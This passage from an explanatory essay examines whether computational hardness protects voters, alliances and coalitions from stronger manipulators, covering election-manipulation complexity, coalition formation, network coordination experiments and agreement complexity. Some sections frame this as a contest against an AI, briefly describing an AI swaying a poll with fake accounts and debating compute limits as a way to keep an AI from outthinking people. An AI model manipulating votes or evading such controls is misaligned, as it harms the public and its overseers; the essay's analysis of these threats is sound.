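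However, Allen notes that when a team has no plan that guarantees it a good result, its opponents may not have one either. The opponents may need to know what the team will do. Wang and colleagues could play against a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked and inspect its network. A coalition facing an AI that keeps its model private and changes its play between encounters would have far fewer chances to practise. The coalition might still benefit from weaknesses that many systems share, as Pelrine did, since the ring attack had already worked on programs nobody had trained it against.

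## Has computational hardness ever protected a group from manipulators?

Voting theorists have tested one version of this idea for more than thirty years. A voter can sometimes get a better result by ranking the candidates dishonestly, which theorists call manipulation even though it involves no fraud. If finding such a ballot were too hard, voters might as well be honest, and complexity would protect the group from manipulation by its own members.

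*AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) gives an example with 209 voters and three options, L, B and U. Under the Borda count, each voter's first choice gets 2 points and the second choice gets 1. Of the voters, 104 prefer L to B to U, 98 prefer B to L to U, and 7 prefer U to B to L.

| Who votes dishonestly | L | B | U | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 306 | 307 | 14 | B |
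| L's supporters, by ranking B last | 306 | 203 | 118 | L |
| L's supporters, and B's supporters by ranking L last | 208 | 203 | 216 | U |

L's supporters gain if they are the only ones who manipulate. If both large groups manipulate, they elect the option that 202 of the 209 voters like least.

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if voters may rank the candidates in any order, every voting rule that picks a single winner from three or more candidates without using randomness has at least one of three defects: the same voter always gets their way, some candidate can never win, or some voter can sometimes gain by lying about their ranking. Almost any group would reject the first two, so every reasonable rule of this kind is open to manipulation.

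### Rules that are hard to manipulate

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested a way around the theorem. There may be a lie that would help a voter, but the voter may have no practical way to find it. They assumed that the manipulator already knows every other ballot, so the only obstacle is computation.

Many common rules give no protection even in this sense. A manipulator can put the favoured candidate first, then fill each lower place with any candidate who can go there without stopping the favourite from winning. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that this greedy method finds a successful ballot whenever one exists under the Borda count, plurality voting and several other rules. The method fails for a rule that chess federations use to break ties by adding up the scores of the opponents a player has beaten. Under that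 rule, moving one candidate can change the totals of several others, and finding a successful ballot is NP-complete.

In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved a similar result for the single transferable vote (STV), which voters use to elect Ireland's president and Australia's House of Representatives. When STV fills a single seat, the count repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers that candidate's ballots to their next choices. Finding a dishonest ballot that succeeds is NP-hard even for one voter, if the number of candidates can grow without limit.

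If votes carry different weights, as at a shareholders' meeting, manipulation can be hard with just three candidates. Under the veto rule, each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. Suppose five shareholders are choosing between plans a, b and c. One of them holds 21 votes and has vetoed a. The other four hold 6, 10, 12 and 16 votes and want a to win.

The four need more than 21 votes against b and more than 21 against c. They have 44 in total, so they must cast exactly 22 against each, which they can do because 6 + 16 = 10 + 12 = 22. Now suppose the largest of the four holds 20 votes instead of 16, and the opponent holds 23. The four then have 48 votes and need 24 against each of b and c, but the closest they can get is 22 and 26, so a loses.

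The shareholders are solving the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a 2016 handbook chapter, Conitzer and Walsh show how to turn any such list into an election of this kind. Partition is NP-complete, so manipulating the veto rule with weighted votes is too. The number of ways to divide the vetoes grows from 16 with four shareholders to over a trillion with 40.

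But this problem is hard only when the weights are very large. A program can go through the shareholders one at a time and keep a list of the totals they can reach. For 40 shareholders with 100,000 votes between them, that takes about 4 million steps. If all votes count equally, the result depends only on how many manipulators cast each of the six possible rankings of three candidates. A coalition of 100 can then vote in about 97 million distinct ways, which a computer can check.

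Conitzer and Walsh describe how adding a preliminary round, which pairs off the candidates and eliminates the loser of each pair, also often makes a voting rule computationally hard to manipulate. In some versions, manipulation is harder than any problem in NP, unless NP contains more than theorists expect. But all these results concern the worst case.

### Rules that are usually easy to manipulate

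Conitzer and Sandholm, who had produced many of the hardness results, explained in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* (2006) why nobody had found such a rule. They describe a simple method of manipulation. The manipulators first work out who would win if they cast some arbitrary set of ballots. Then, for each other candidate, they work out who would win if they all ranked that candidate first and the original winner last.

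This method finds every result the manipulators can bring about if two conditions hold. First, they must be able to elect exactly two different candidates. Second, if a candidate can win at all, a rival must never win when the manipulators rank that candidate first and the rival last. If 90% of manipulable elections meet both conditions, then at least 90% are easy to manipulate. The theorem holds for any distribution of votes and any rule whose winner is quick to compute.

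The conditions seem to hold very often. Conitzer and Sandholm generated 1,000 manipulable elections for each setting they tested. With three candidates, one manipulator and voters whose rankings were noisy estimates of a "correct" one, the share meeting both conditions approached 100% for every common rule as the electorate grew. With random votes, it still exceeded 70% for each rule. With five candidates, it approached 100% for every rule except STV, for which they had only a conservative lower bound. Large electorates rarely produce near-ties between two candidates, and even more rarely among three.

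The theorem would not apply to a rule whose winner is hard to compute, but officials need a practical way to count the votes, and manipulators could use the same method. Conitzer and Sandholm also mention a rule that counts a ballot only if it contains the solution to a hard factoring problem. This resembles cryptography, but a ballot would no longer just express a preference.

In 2007, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein constructed a "junta" distribution, which concentrates on hard instances, and proved that a greedy method rarely fails on it. Their result applies to scoring rules, which award points for each place on a ballot, with a fixed number of candidates. They argued informally that a method that works on a junta distribution should also work on more ordinary ones. Nobody had proved this, and Faliszewski and Procaccia report that other researchers considered junta distributions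 to be of limited use.

Other theorists asked how often a random lie would succeed. In 2008 Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan assumed three candidates, voters whose rankings are independent and uniformly random, and a rule that treats all candidates alike and is far from a dictatorship. They proved that at least one voter who switches to a random ballot will get a better result with probability at least a constant divided by n, the number of voters. With three candidates a voter has only six ballots to try, so the proof matters mainly because it shows that opportunities to manipulate aren't extremely rare. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) removes the condition that the rule must treat candidates alike.

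Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to q ≥ 4 candidates, again for uniformly random votes and rules that treat candidates alike. If the rule differs from every dictatorship on at least a fraction ε of all possible sets of ballots, the probability that some voter can gain by lying is at least

10⁻⁴ · ε² · n⁻³ · q⁻³⁰.

They conclude that computational hardness can't hide manipulations completely. The theorem shows that opportunities don't become exponentially rare as elections grow. However, for 100 voters, four candidates and ε = 0.1, the formula guarantees a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰, which is far too small to concern anyone running an election. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011), by Mossel and Rácz, covers rules that favour some candidates and notes that its bounds are not tight. Experiments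 give a better idea of what a manipulator would face.

STV suits such experiments because it is hard for a single voter to manipulate in the worst case. In *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote*, Walsh (2009) simulated millions of elections with up to 128 candidates and 128 other voters. The best known worst-case bound on a single manipulator's search grows like 1.62ᵐ for m candidates, which exceeds 10²⁶ when m is 128. With random votes, the average search grew like 1.008ᵐ, so it less than tripled even with 128 candidates. With strongly correlated votes, it grew like only 1.001ᵐ.

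Walsh also drew votes from a faculty hiring committee and from ten teams of scientists who ranked trajectories for a NASA spacecraft. Checking whether an election could be manipulated took a few minutes at most, and usually seconds. Unlike the random logical formulas discussed earlier, these elections didn't become much harder to check near the point where a manipulation was just possible.

"Easy" here includes elections in which the program quickly proved that the voter couldn't change the result. This was usually the case when there were many voters. Those results were safe because one vote rarely matters.

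### Coalitions of manipulators

A group of manipulators has more influence than one manipulator, but it has to coordinate its ballots. Under the Borda count, the greedy method works for one manipulator, but the problem is NP-hard for two. Adding a second team member also makes planning harder, raising its complexity to NEXP.

The difference between perfectly chosen ballots and ballots that are easy to find can matter very little in practice. Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that, under the Borda count, a greedy method needs at most one manipulator more than the minimum. If two people could elect their candidate with perfectly chosen ballots, three can do it with ballots the method finds easily.

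A coalition's size usually matters much more than its computing ability. Procaccia and Rosenschein showed that, for most scoring rules and many distributions of votes, a coalition can almost never change the result if its size grows more slowly than √n, where n is the number of other voters. If it grows faster than √n, it almost always can. Lirong Xia and Conitzer extended this to a much larger class of rules, including STV. The square root appears because random votes largely cancel out. In 10,000 coin tosses, for example, the gap between heads and tails is typically around 100.

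These theorems don't cover coalitions whose size is close to √n. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, studied that case for the veto rule, with three candidates and randomly weighted votes. The probability that a coalition of m members could get its candidate elected closely followed

1 − ⅔ · e^(−m/√n).

The curve starts at one third because the candidate may win without help. For 10,000 other voters, it gives these probabilities:

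| Coalition members | Share of the other voters | Probability that their candidate can win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 100 | 1% | 75% |
| 300 | 3% | 97% |

Most real electorates are less evenly balanced than this. If 55% of 10,000 voters prefer one of two leading candidates, that candidate is about 1,000 votes ahead, and a coalition of 100 can't change the result. Whether the electorate is evenly balanced or not, comparing the coalition's size with the likely margin is usually enough to predict the outcome.

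The computation was easy even for coalitions of the critical size. To find hard instances, Walsh had to construct "hung" elections, in which every other voter vetoes the coalition's candidate and the coalition has exactly twice their combined weight. The manipulators must then split their votes exactly in half, like the four shareholders. The search became hard when the weights had about as many binary digits as there were manipulators. With 60 manipulators, the weights would run up to about 10¹⁸, far more votes than any company's shares carry. Adding one voter with a random veto of similar weight made the problem easy again.

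### Random votes and full information

The main argument for complexity as a protection is that many of the results against it assume uniformly random votes. Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, agrees that correlated preferences might make manipulation very different in practice. Faliszewski and Procaccia concluded that all the work so far suggested no reasonable rule is usually hard to manipulate, but that structured votes left the question open. Six years later, Conitzer and Walsh wrote that Mossel and Rácz's theorem seemed to be the "gold standard" among results about random votes, but they still called the assumption of random votes unrealistic.

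Realistic structure in votes usually seems to make manipulation easier, which weakens the defence. One common structure is a left–right spectrum on which each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. Conitzer and Walsh report that this often but not always makes manipulation easier. Walsh's correlated votes also made STV easier to manipulate, and his hung elections became easy after one small change.

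The assumption of full information is a more serious problem for the critics. Researchers assume manipulators can see every other ballot because a problem that is hard with full information should also be hard with less. That supports the hardness results, but a problem that is easy with full information may still be hard with less. Walsh's program could find a successful ballot in seconds because it was given everyone else's votes. A voter with only an opinion poll might not be able to find one, even with unlimited computing power. Secret ballots may therefore protect elections even when manipulation is computationally easy with full information.

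Uncertainty about other manipulators matters too, as L's supporters found when B's supporters also tried to manipulate the vote. Arkadii Slinko and Shaun White studied coalitions in which one member announces a dishonest ballot and the others may or may not copy it. They call the ballot safe if it never leads to a worse result, no matter how many members copy it. For the Borda count and some other rules, a safe ballot is easy to compute.

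None of this research seems to document a real election in which computational difficulty was what stopped a manipulator.

### From elections to a contest with an AI

A coalition that relies on NP-hardness to protect its decisions from an AI would be repeating the 1989 proposal against a better-equipped manipulator. Faliszewski and Procaccia point out that software agents have the patience and computing power to analyse elections thoroughly, and are under no moral obligation to vote honestly. An AI might also cast many votes. In an evenly split online poll of a million people, √n is only 1,000, so a few thousand fake accounts could decide the result without solving any hard problem. Checking voters' identities would protect the poll better than a complicated voting rule.

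Some rules remove the incentive to lie, so they work however capable the voter is. One such rule draws two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that no single voter can gain by lying under this rule, though their proof doesn't cover groups that trade votes. Even a candidate who would beat each of the others head to head often loses under this rule, because the draw leaves them out. With five candidates, such a candidate wins only 40% of the time.

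The experiments are much weaker evidence about a longer contest. Walsh's manipulators only had to find a best response, because they knew the rules and chose once, against fixed ballots. In a conflict, the other side can hide what it knows and change its plans in reply, and problems of this kind are in much higher complexity classes. Even elections may become harder when every voter is strategic. Conitzer and Walsh say that if voters vote in turn and each anticipates the rest, the complexity of predicting the winner is unknown, and the problem may be PSPACE-complete.

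It is still unclear whether typical instances of those harder problems are hard. Voting researchers spent about twenty years on the same question for problems with explicit rules and easily simulated instances, and most of their evidence was against the idea that hardness protects against manipulation.

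## Do real coalitions run into these limits, or into others first?

The manipulators in the voting experiments already knew who was on their side and what they wanted. The members of a real coalition have to decide among themselves who will work with whom, what each will do, and how to share the burdens and gains. Theorists have turned these decisions into computational problems and shown that many versions are hard. But those results limit a coalition only if it tries to find the best arrangement or to prove that an arrangement is stable, which alliances, firms and states seldom do.

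### Choosing who works with whom

Three countries can divide into alliances in five ways. All three can join together, any one can stay out while the other two join, or all can stay separate. Ten countries can divide in 115,975 ways, and twenty in about 5 × 10¹³.

*Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, 1998) studies how to choose among these divisions. It assumes that every possible coalition has a known, non-negative value and that a division is worth the sum of its coalitions' values. Finding the best division is NP-hard if the values come in a compact form. For example, suppose we list the trios of relief organisations that could run a camp together. Each listed trio is worth 3 points, and every other coalition is worth nothing. A division of n organisations scores n points only if it places all of them in listed trios, and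 deciding whether this is possible is a standard NP-complete problem.

A planner can guarantee how close its choice comes to the best division after examining a small share of the possible divisions. It examines the coalition of all n parties and every split into two groups, 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions in total. Every possible coalition appears in one of these, because any group can stand on one side with everyone else on the other. The best division contains at most n coalitions, and none of them is worth more than the best division the planner has seen, so the best division is worth at most n times as much as the one the planner has found. Sandholm and colleagues prove that no method can give any such guarantee after examining fewer divisions.

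| Parties | Possible coalitions | Possible divisions | Divisions examined for the guarantee | Steps to find the best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 | 512 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 524,288 | 3.5 × 10⁹ |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 8.5 × 10²³ | 5.4 × 10⁸ | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |

For 20 parties, the search covers about one division in 99 million, but its guarantee is weak because the best division might still be 20 times better than the best one found. Examining one more division, the one where everyone works alone, reduces that factor to 10. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014) credits Sandholm and colleagues with the first method for this problem that a planner can stop at any time and still have a bound.

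The table's last column covers dynamic programming, an exact method that Yun Yeh applied to this problem in 1986. It starts with the smallest groups and checks whether each does better as one coalition or split into two parts, whose best values it has already computed. This takes about 3ⁿ steps for n parties. At a billion steps per second, a laptop would need only seconds for 20 parties and about three weeks for NATO's 32 members. The enormous number of divisions is therefore not much of an obstacle for an alliance of ordinary size.

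Supplying the values is much harder. With 20 parties, somebody has to estimate what each of about a million coalitions could achieve. Each estimate depends on the best plan that coalition could carry out, and finding that plan may require solving a Dec-POMDP. The model also assumes that a coalition's value doesn't depend on what outsiders do, which is rarely true in a conflict.

If merging two groups never makes them worse off, the parties don't need to search for the best division, because it is a single coalition of everyone. Sandholm and colleagues explain that this condition often fails because larger groups take more effort to coordinate. A common enemy makes a single large coalition more attractive, but doesn't remove that extra effort.

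### Whether a deal will hold

A deal is stable if no group of members could do better by leaving together. In 1994 Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou studied stability in a simple model where each pair of parties has a number, positive if they help each other and negative if they get in each other's way. A coalition is worth the sum of the numbers for all the pairs inside it.

Suppose everyone works together and each pair splits its number equally. A group then receives the full numbers for pairs within it, plus half the numbers for pairs between its members and everyone else. If it leaves, it keeps only the numbers for pairs within it, so it gains by leaving exactly when the numbers for its pairs with the others add up to less than zero. In that case, either the group or the rest would gain by leaving under any other way of sharing too, because the two are worth more apart than together.

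A stable deal therefore exists if and only if, for every way of splitting the network in two, the numbers on the links between the two sides add up to zero or more. This condition always holds if no pair has a negative number. If some pairs do, deciding whether any split violates it is NP-complete. With 20 parties there are only 524,287 splits to check, but with 60 there are more than 10¹⁷.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later described coalitions differently, listing only the groups that achieve something extra by working together. With this description, checking whether a proposed deal is stable is easy, but deciding whether any stable deal exists is NP-complete. The hard part is working out how much everyone could achieve together. If that figure is known and members can pay each other, deciding whether a stable deal exists takes polynomial time.

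A coalition might survive because none of its members notices a profitable way to leave. As with voting, this is poor protection against a better-equipped opponent, who could look for the group of members with the most to gain from leaving and make them an offer.

### Laptops, markets and rules of thumb

The computer scientist Kamal Jain said of market equilibria, "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market." On one view, the same limit applies to institutions in general, because they consist of people and machines that calculate and exchange messages, and a computer with the same information could in principle simulate them. If no fast algorithm can always find an equilibrium, no market or parliament can always find one quickly either. Hamilton and colleagues make a similar argument about growing human societies.

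In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people and organisations decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard, rather than looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. If one plan in a thousand is good enough, a planner that picks plans at random examines about a thousand on average before finding one, whether there are a million plans or 10¹³.

Satisficing doesn't make a hard problem easy if the standard is fixed and high, because the yes/no version of the problem already requires only a plan that reaches a set threshold. But Simon's planners lower their standards when they keep failing, which lets them finish, but with a worse plan.

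Institutions also replace many decisions with rules. A 1949 treaty commits NATO members to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, so they don't work out the best possible alliance in every crisis. In the Second World War, the Western Allies put their forces in Europe under one supreme commander, which left governments far fewer decisions to negotiate. Governments also settle many disputes over money by applying last year's formula. These arrangements aren't optimal, but governments could adopt them without proving that they were.

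Jain's argument about finding an equilibrium in every case is sound, but a working alliance doesn't need one. Simon's account is closer to what alliances do. Acting that way exposes them to a different problem, because an opponent who knows a coalition's rules can look for a best response.

### Groups of people on hard problems

In *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks* (2006), Kearns, Suri and Montfort tested how well groups of people solve such problems from local information. In each run, 38 University of Pennsylvania students controlled one point each in a network and had to colour the points so that no two linked points matched, using the fewest colours that could work. They could communicate only by changing colours, and in most runs each student saw only the colours of direct neighbours. The students earned $5 for a success within five minutes.

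They solved 31 of the 38 runs, half of them in 44 seconds or less. The table also gives the number of colour changes needed by a simple algorithm, which repeatedly picks a point that has the same colour as a neighbour and gives it a colour none of its neighbours has, or a random one if no such colour exists.

| Network | Colours | Solved by people | Average time (seconds) | Colour changes by the computer method |
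|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ring | 2 | 5 of 6 | 144 | 378 |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 2 | 7 of 7 | 121 | 687 |
| Ring with 20 extra links | 2 | 6 of 6 | 66 | 8,265 |
| Ring with two leaders | 2 | 7 of 7 | 41 | 8,797 |
| Hub network, 2 links per newcomer | 3 | 2 of 6 | 220 | 1,744 |
| Hub network, 3 links per newcomer | 4 | 4 of 6 | 155 | 4,703 |

Extra links made the ring easier for people and harder for the computer method. People struggled most with the hub networks, which grow by linking each new member to two or three existing ones, usually those with many links already.

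These particular networks are easy to colour, so NP-hardness does not explain the students' failures, even though colouring with two colours is easy for a computer and colouring with three is NP-complete in general. A planner who knew the order in which members joined could colour them in that order. Each newcomer has links to only two or three earlier members, so one of the three or four colours is always free. The students failed because none of them could do this.

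Showing everyone the whole network made the rings faster to solve but the hub networks harder. All four attempts at hub networks with a full view failed. Kearns and colleagues suggest that the students may have had too much to look at, or neglected their own part of the task. In a later study, *From “In” to “Over”*, individuals with a full view performed impressively when solving whole-network problems alone, so a full view may do harm mainly when many people react to it at once.

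Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010), in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, gave 36 students a colouring task and a consensus task, in which everyone had to choose the same colour. The students solved all 18 colouring runs and 17 of the 18 consensus runs within three minutes. For a single planner, consensus is trivial and colouring is NP-hard. But in networks of close-knit clusters with few links between them, the students took longer to reach consensus than to solve the colouring task. Each cluster quickly agreed on a colour and then had to compete with neighbouring clusters' choices. More long-distance links made consensus easier and colouring harder.

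Over about six years of such experiments, the subjects earned 88% of what they could have earned with perfect coordination. A task's complexity class was a poor guide to how well they did. But the groups were small, and their instances were far too small to be hard for any computer, so the experiments don't show how a coalition would do on instances large enough for the theorems to matter.

Who had links to whom also affected whose preference won. In 27 runs, every player earned something if all chose the same colour, but a well-connected minority earned more for red and everyone else earned more for blue. The group agreed in 24 runs, each time on the minority's colour. Giese, Gaisbauer and colleagues (2023), in *The role of position in consensus dynamics of polarizable networks*, similarly found that when two members of a group of seven preferred different outcomes, the one with more neighbours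 was more likely to win. Connections between leaders seem to matter less. In *Bringing leaders of network subgroups closer together does not facilitate consensus* (2024), 16 people formed two factions with opposite preferences, and shortening the path between the faction leaders didn't help the factions agree.

The Pennsylvania groups did worst when they had to build their own networks, reaching agreement in only 41% of runs. Players could buy links, but each preferred others to pay for them. In *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree* (2023), each player had a fixed number of links to direct, so nobody could save money by relying on links that others made. Those players tended to link to people who disagreed with them, which kept the network from splitting into camps.

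### Limits that remain with unlimited computation

Suppose each of ten allies can spend €1 million on a shared defence, and every million spent brings each ally €300,000 in benefits. If all contribute, each ends up €2 million better off. But any ally that stops paying saves €1 million and loses only €300,000, whatever the others do. The allies can work this out in a minute, but doing so doesn't give them a reason to contribute. In 1966 Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser used similar reasoning to explain why NATO's larger members carried a disproportionate share of its costs. As the blogger Sean Goedecke argues, defection comes from incentives, and greater intelligence can make it more tempting.

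Private information creates another limit. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item. If each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between €0 and €1 million, no voluntary bargaining procedure without an outside subsidy can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only if the buyer values it at least €250,000 more than the seller does. Even with unlimited computing power, they would lose about 16% of the possible gains from trade.

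The Pennsylvania group saw something similar in a bargaining experiment, where pairs of neighbours could share $2 if they agreed how to split it. Subjects earned about 92% of the maximum, and would have earned about 97% if they had closed the deals still available when time ran out. So more of the loss came from failing to agree on a split than from failing to find the right partners. This is only one experiment with small sums, but it fits the theory that incentives become a problem before computation does.

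### How much talking agreement takes

Allies may also disagree about the facts. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two honest, perfectly rational people who start with the same prior (the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence) can't knowingly disagree. If each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the estimates must be equal. Aumann didn't say how long they would have to talk to reach that point.

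Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), expected to find that the conversation could be impossibly long, and proved the opposite. To bring two estimates between 0 and 1 within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of messages they need is at most of the order of

1 / (δε²).

The limit on how many messages two people need to roughly agree doesn't depend on how much they know. As long as the chance that they disagree by more than ε is above δ, each message raises the average square of the latest estimate by at least δε². That average can't exceed 1, so they need at most 1/(δε²) messages, or about 1,000 when ε and δ are both 0.1. For N people in a network where a message can reach anyone in at most d steps, the limit is Nd²/(δε²).

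The calculations are a bigger problem than the messages. Aaronson's method for people with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and in the same example the exponent is around a billion. He calls the method impractical, but still concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement and that theorists should question the assumption that everyone starts with the same prior.

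Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops that assumption and extends the analysis to N agents who must agree on M objectives. He is interested in groups that include both people and AI systems, but the mathematics applies equally to a coalition of people. The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), proves that in some cases the agents must exchange at least on the order of

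M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, however intelligent they are. Nayebi concludes that developers can't align AI with every human value and should seek agreement on a short list. But this bound alone is small. For ten parties, five objectives and ε = 0.1, it comes to about 1,700 bits, or 200 characters of text, if we ignore the constant factor.

Different priors can make agreement far more expensive. Nayebi also studies a class of procedures in which the agents first build a common prior and no single bit changes anyone's beliefs too sharply. In the worst case, these need on the order of

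M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε))

bits, where D is the number of possible states of the world and ν measures how far apart the priors are. If 30 yes/no facts describe the world and ν is 0.1, the same ten parties need about 7 gigabytes. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits per second, so one person would have to talk for more than 40 years. With 50 facts, the figure rises to 7 petabytes. These numbers describe the worst case for one class of procedures, but they support Aaronson's view that differing priors are the deeper problem.

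Reaching agreement also doesn't ensure a good decision. Suppose only one of 1,024 possible convoy routes is safe. Two allies each hold a random ten-bit code, and adding the codes bit by bit, without carrying, gives the number of the safe route. Neither ally can learn anything about the safe route from their own code alone, so both consider every route equally likely. They agree perfectly from the start, but if they choose a route on that basis, they have one chance in 1,024 of picking the safe one. If one ally read their ten-bit code to the other, the other could work out the safe route.

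*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who keep announcing which action they expect to be best until they agree. It proves that the value of the action they agree on can fall exponentially as the number of bits needed for a good decision grows, and that they may exchange arbitrarily many bits before agreeing even when a few would be enough. Allies would often do better to share specific facts than to argue until their conclusions match.

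### What AI assistants could change

AI assistants could help most with searching and communicating. In 1998, Sandholm and colleagues expected software agents to find profitable short-term coalitions better than people can when there are many combinations to consider. An AI model could now also draft estimates of what each coalition might achieve, which dynamic programming does not provide. Nobody seems to have tested whether such estimates would be good enough for a real alliance.

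Simple programs have already helped groups coordinate. In 2017 Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis ran a colouring game with 4,000 people, in groups of 20 that could include 3 bots. When the bots held central positions and chose a random colour 10% of the time, the median solution time fell by 56%. The random choices disturbed arrangements in which people were stuck. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* finds that groups made up entirely of simple programs also need some randomness to succeed, but that too much prevents them from ever settling. Diplomats would probably not want an ally who acts at random, but an assistant could serve the same purpose by proposing unusual compromises.

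Better communication channels may help too. *Does communication help people coordinate?* reports an experiment that added text chat to a consensus game for groups of 20 people. Messages to neighbours made almost no difference, but messages to the whole group improved the results considerably. An assistant that summarises everybody's position for everybody else could provide a similar channel in a large negotiation.

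Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator in 2024. It read the written opinions of people in small groups, drafted a statement the group might endorse, and revised it in response to their criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The participants had little to gain by misrepresenting their views on the political questions they discussed, but allies negotiating over money or troops often have a lot to gain by doing so.

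An assistant that only passes on what its users tell it is still subject to Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit, because their theorem covers every procedure that relies on the parties' own reports. An assistant that could check the facts might avoid it. In 2025 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed using AI models as trusted intermediaries that read confidential data from several parties and reveal only an agreed result. Two governments could let such a model inspect their stockpiles and report only whether each could keep its promises. They would have to trust the model, its developer and the computers it runs on. If their opponent were itself an AI, they would first need to be sure that it had no influence over the intermediary.

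## How much advantage can a stronger planner gain on a problem that is hard for everyone?

Two planners can fall short of the best possible plan by very different amounts. Complexity theory gives one reason to expect the difference to be small. If each improvement takes far more computing than the last, even an enormous lead in computing yields only a slightly better plan. Since at least 2005, people have used this reasoning to argue that a superhuman AI would be less formidable than it sounds. Critics reply that a slightly better plan may be enough to win, and that planners differ in more than computing power.

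### The argument from steep costs

In August 2005 Phil Goetz argued on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, that the computation needed for reasoning grows exponentially with the number of things a mind reasons about. He concluded that people could stop an AI from outthinking them by giving it a tenth to a hundredth of a human's computing power. Chris Paget replied that this assumes the brain uses more than 1% of its theoretical capacity. If it uses less, a more efficient AI could keep up with humans despite the restriction.

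Goetz's own premise also undermines his safeguard. If considering one more thing doubles the computation required, an AI with a hundredth of a person's computing power can consider only about seven fewer things at once than the person can, so reducing its computing power does little to weaken it.

Särelä (2005), in *Re: Complexity tells us to maybe not fear UFAI* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), thought complexity was relevant, but that restricting an AI's computing power would not help much if the problems it needed to solve had good, fast approximation algorithms. He also questioned the popular story of runaway progress in which an AI designs faster chips, uses them to design the next generation in half the time, and so on. The story assumes that each generation is about as hard to design as the last, but chipmakers had kept doubling the power of their chips only by putting exponentially more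 computer time and human effort into design. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up this pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

The novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, put numbers on a similar argument in 2014 and later revised them. Suppose a team with a combined intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2, and the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. If a designer's capacity is proportional to its own intelligence, an AI of intelligence N can design a successor of intelligence

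N′ = 2√N.

The first AI designs one that is about 41% more intelligent, which designs one that is 19% more intelligent than itself. The gains keep shrinking, and intelligence approaches 4, twice the first AI's level. Naam concludes that runaway growth requires the difficulty of designing minds to grow almost linearly. He adds that Intel has long used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, without runaway growth.

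Naam's ceiling depends on every designer having the same hardware and the same amount of time. If each AI has R times the original team's resources, the formula becomes N′ = 2√(RN) and the ceiling rises to 4R. A thousand times more resources would raise it from 4 to 4,000. If the difficulty instead doubled with every extra unit of intelligence, the same increase in resources would raise the ceiling only from 4 to about 16. The conclusion therefore depends on how fast difficulty grows with intelligence, which nobody has measured. Hertling's friendly rebuttal, *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), compares the whole question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations from a series of poorly known probabilities.

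Barak and Edelman base their case on chaos, which limits forecasts in much the same way. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every three days. A planner who measures the present a million times more precisely than its rival gains 20 doublings, so its forecasts stay useful 60 days longer. That helps a lot in planning next month but almost not at all in planning the next decade. Barak and Edelman consider their claims more likely true than false, but not proven. Their comparison also assumes people have their own AI tools.

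A planner may not need long forecasts if it can keep correcting its course. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by Gwern Branwen, cites John von Neumann's idea that people could predict the weather's stable processes and control its unstable ones. Similarly, someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict where it will lean in a minute, but can keep it upright by reacting to where it is leaning now. A planner that reacts faster than a person could balance a shorter broom, which tips over more quickly.

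### What a million times more computing buys

How much a lead in computing is worth depends on how fast the cost of planning grows. If the cost grows like cⁿ, F times more computing adds log F / log c to the size a planner can handle. If it grows like nᵏ, F times more computing multiplies that size by the k-th root of F. For a factor of a million:

| Cost of handling size n | Effect of a million times more computing |
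|---|---|
| n² | 1,000 times the size |
| n³ | 100 times the size |
| 1.008ⁿ | about 1,730 added to the size |
| 1.62ⁿ | about 29 added |
| 2ⁿ | about 20 added |
| 10ⁿ | 6 added |

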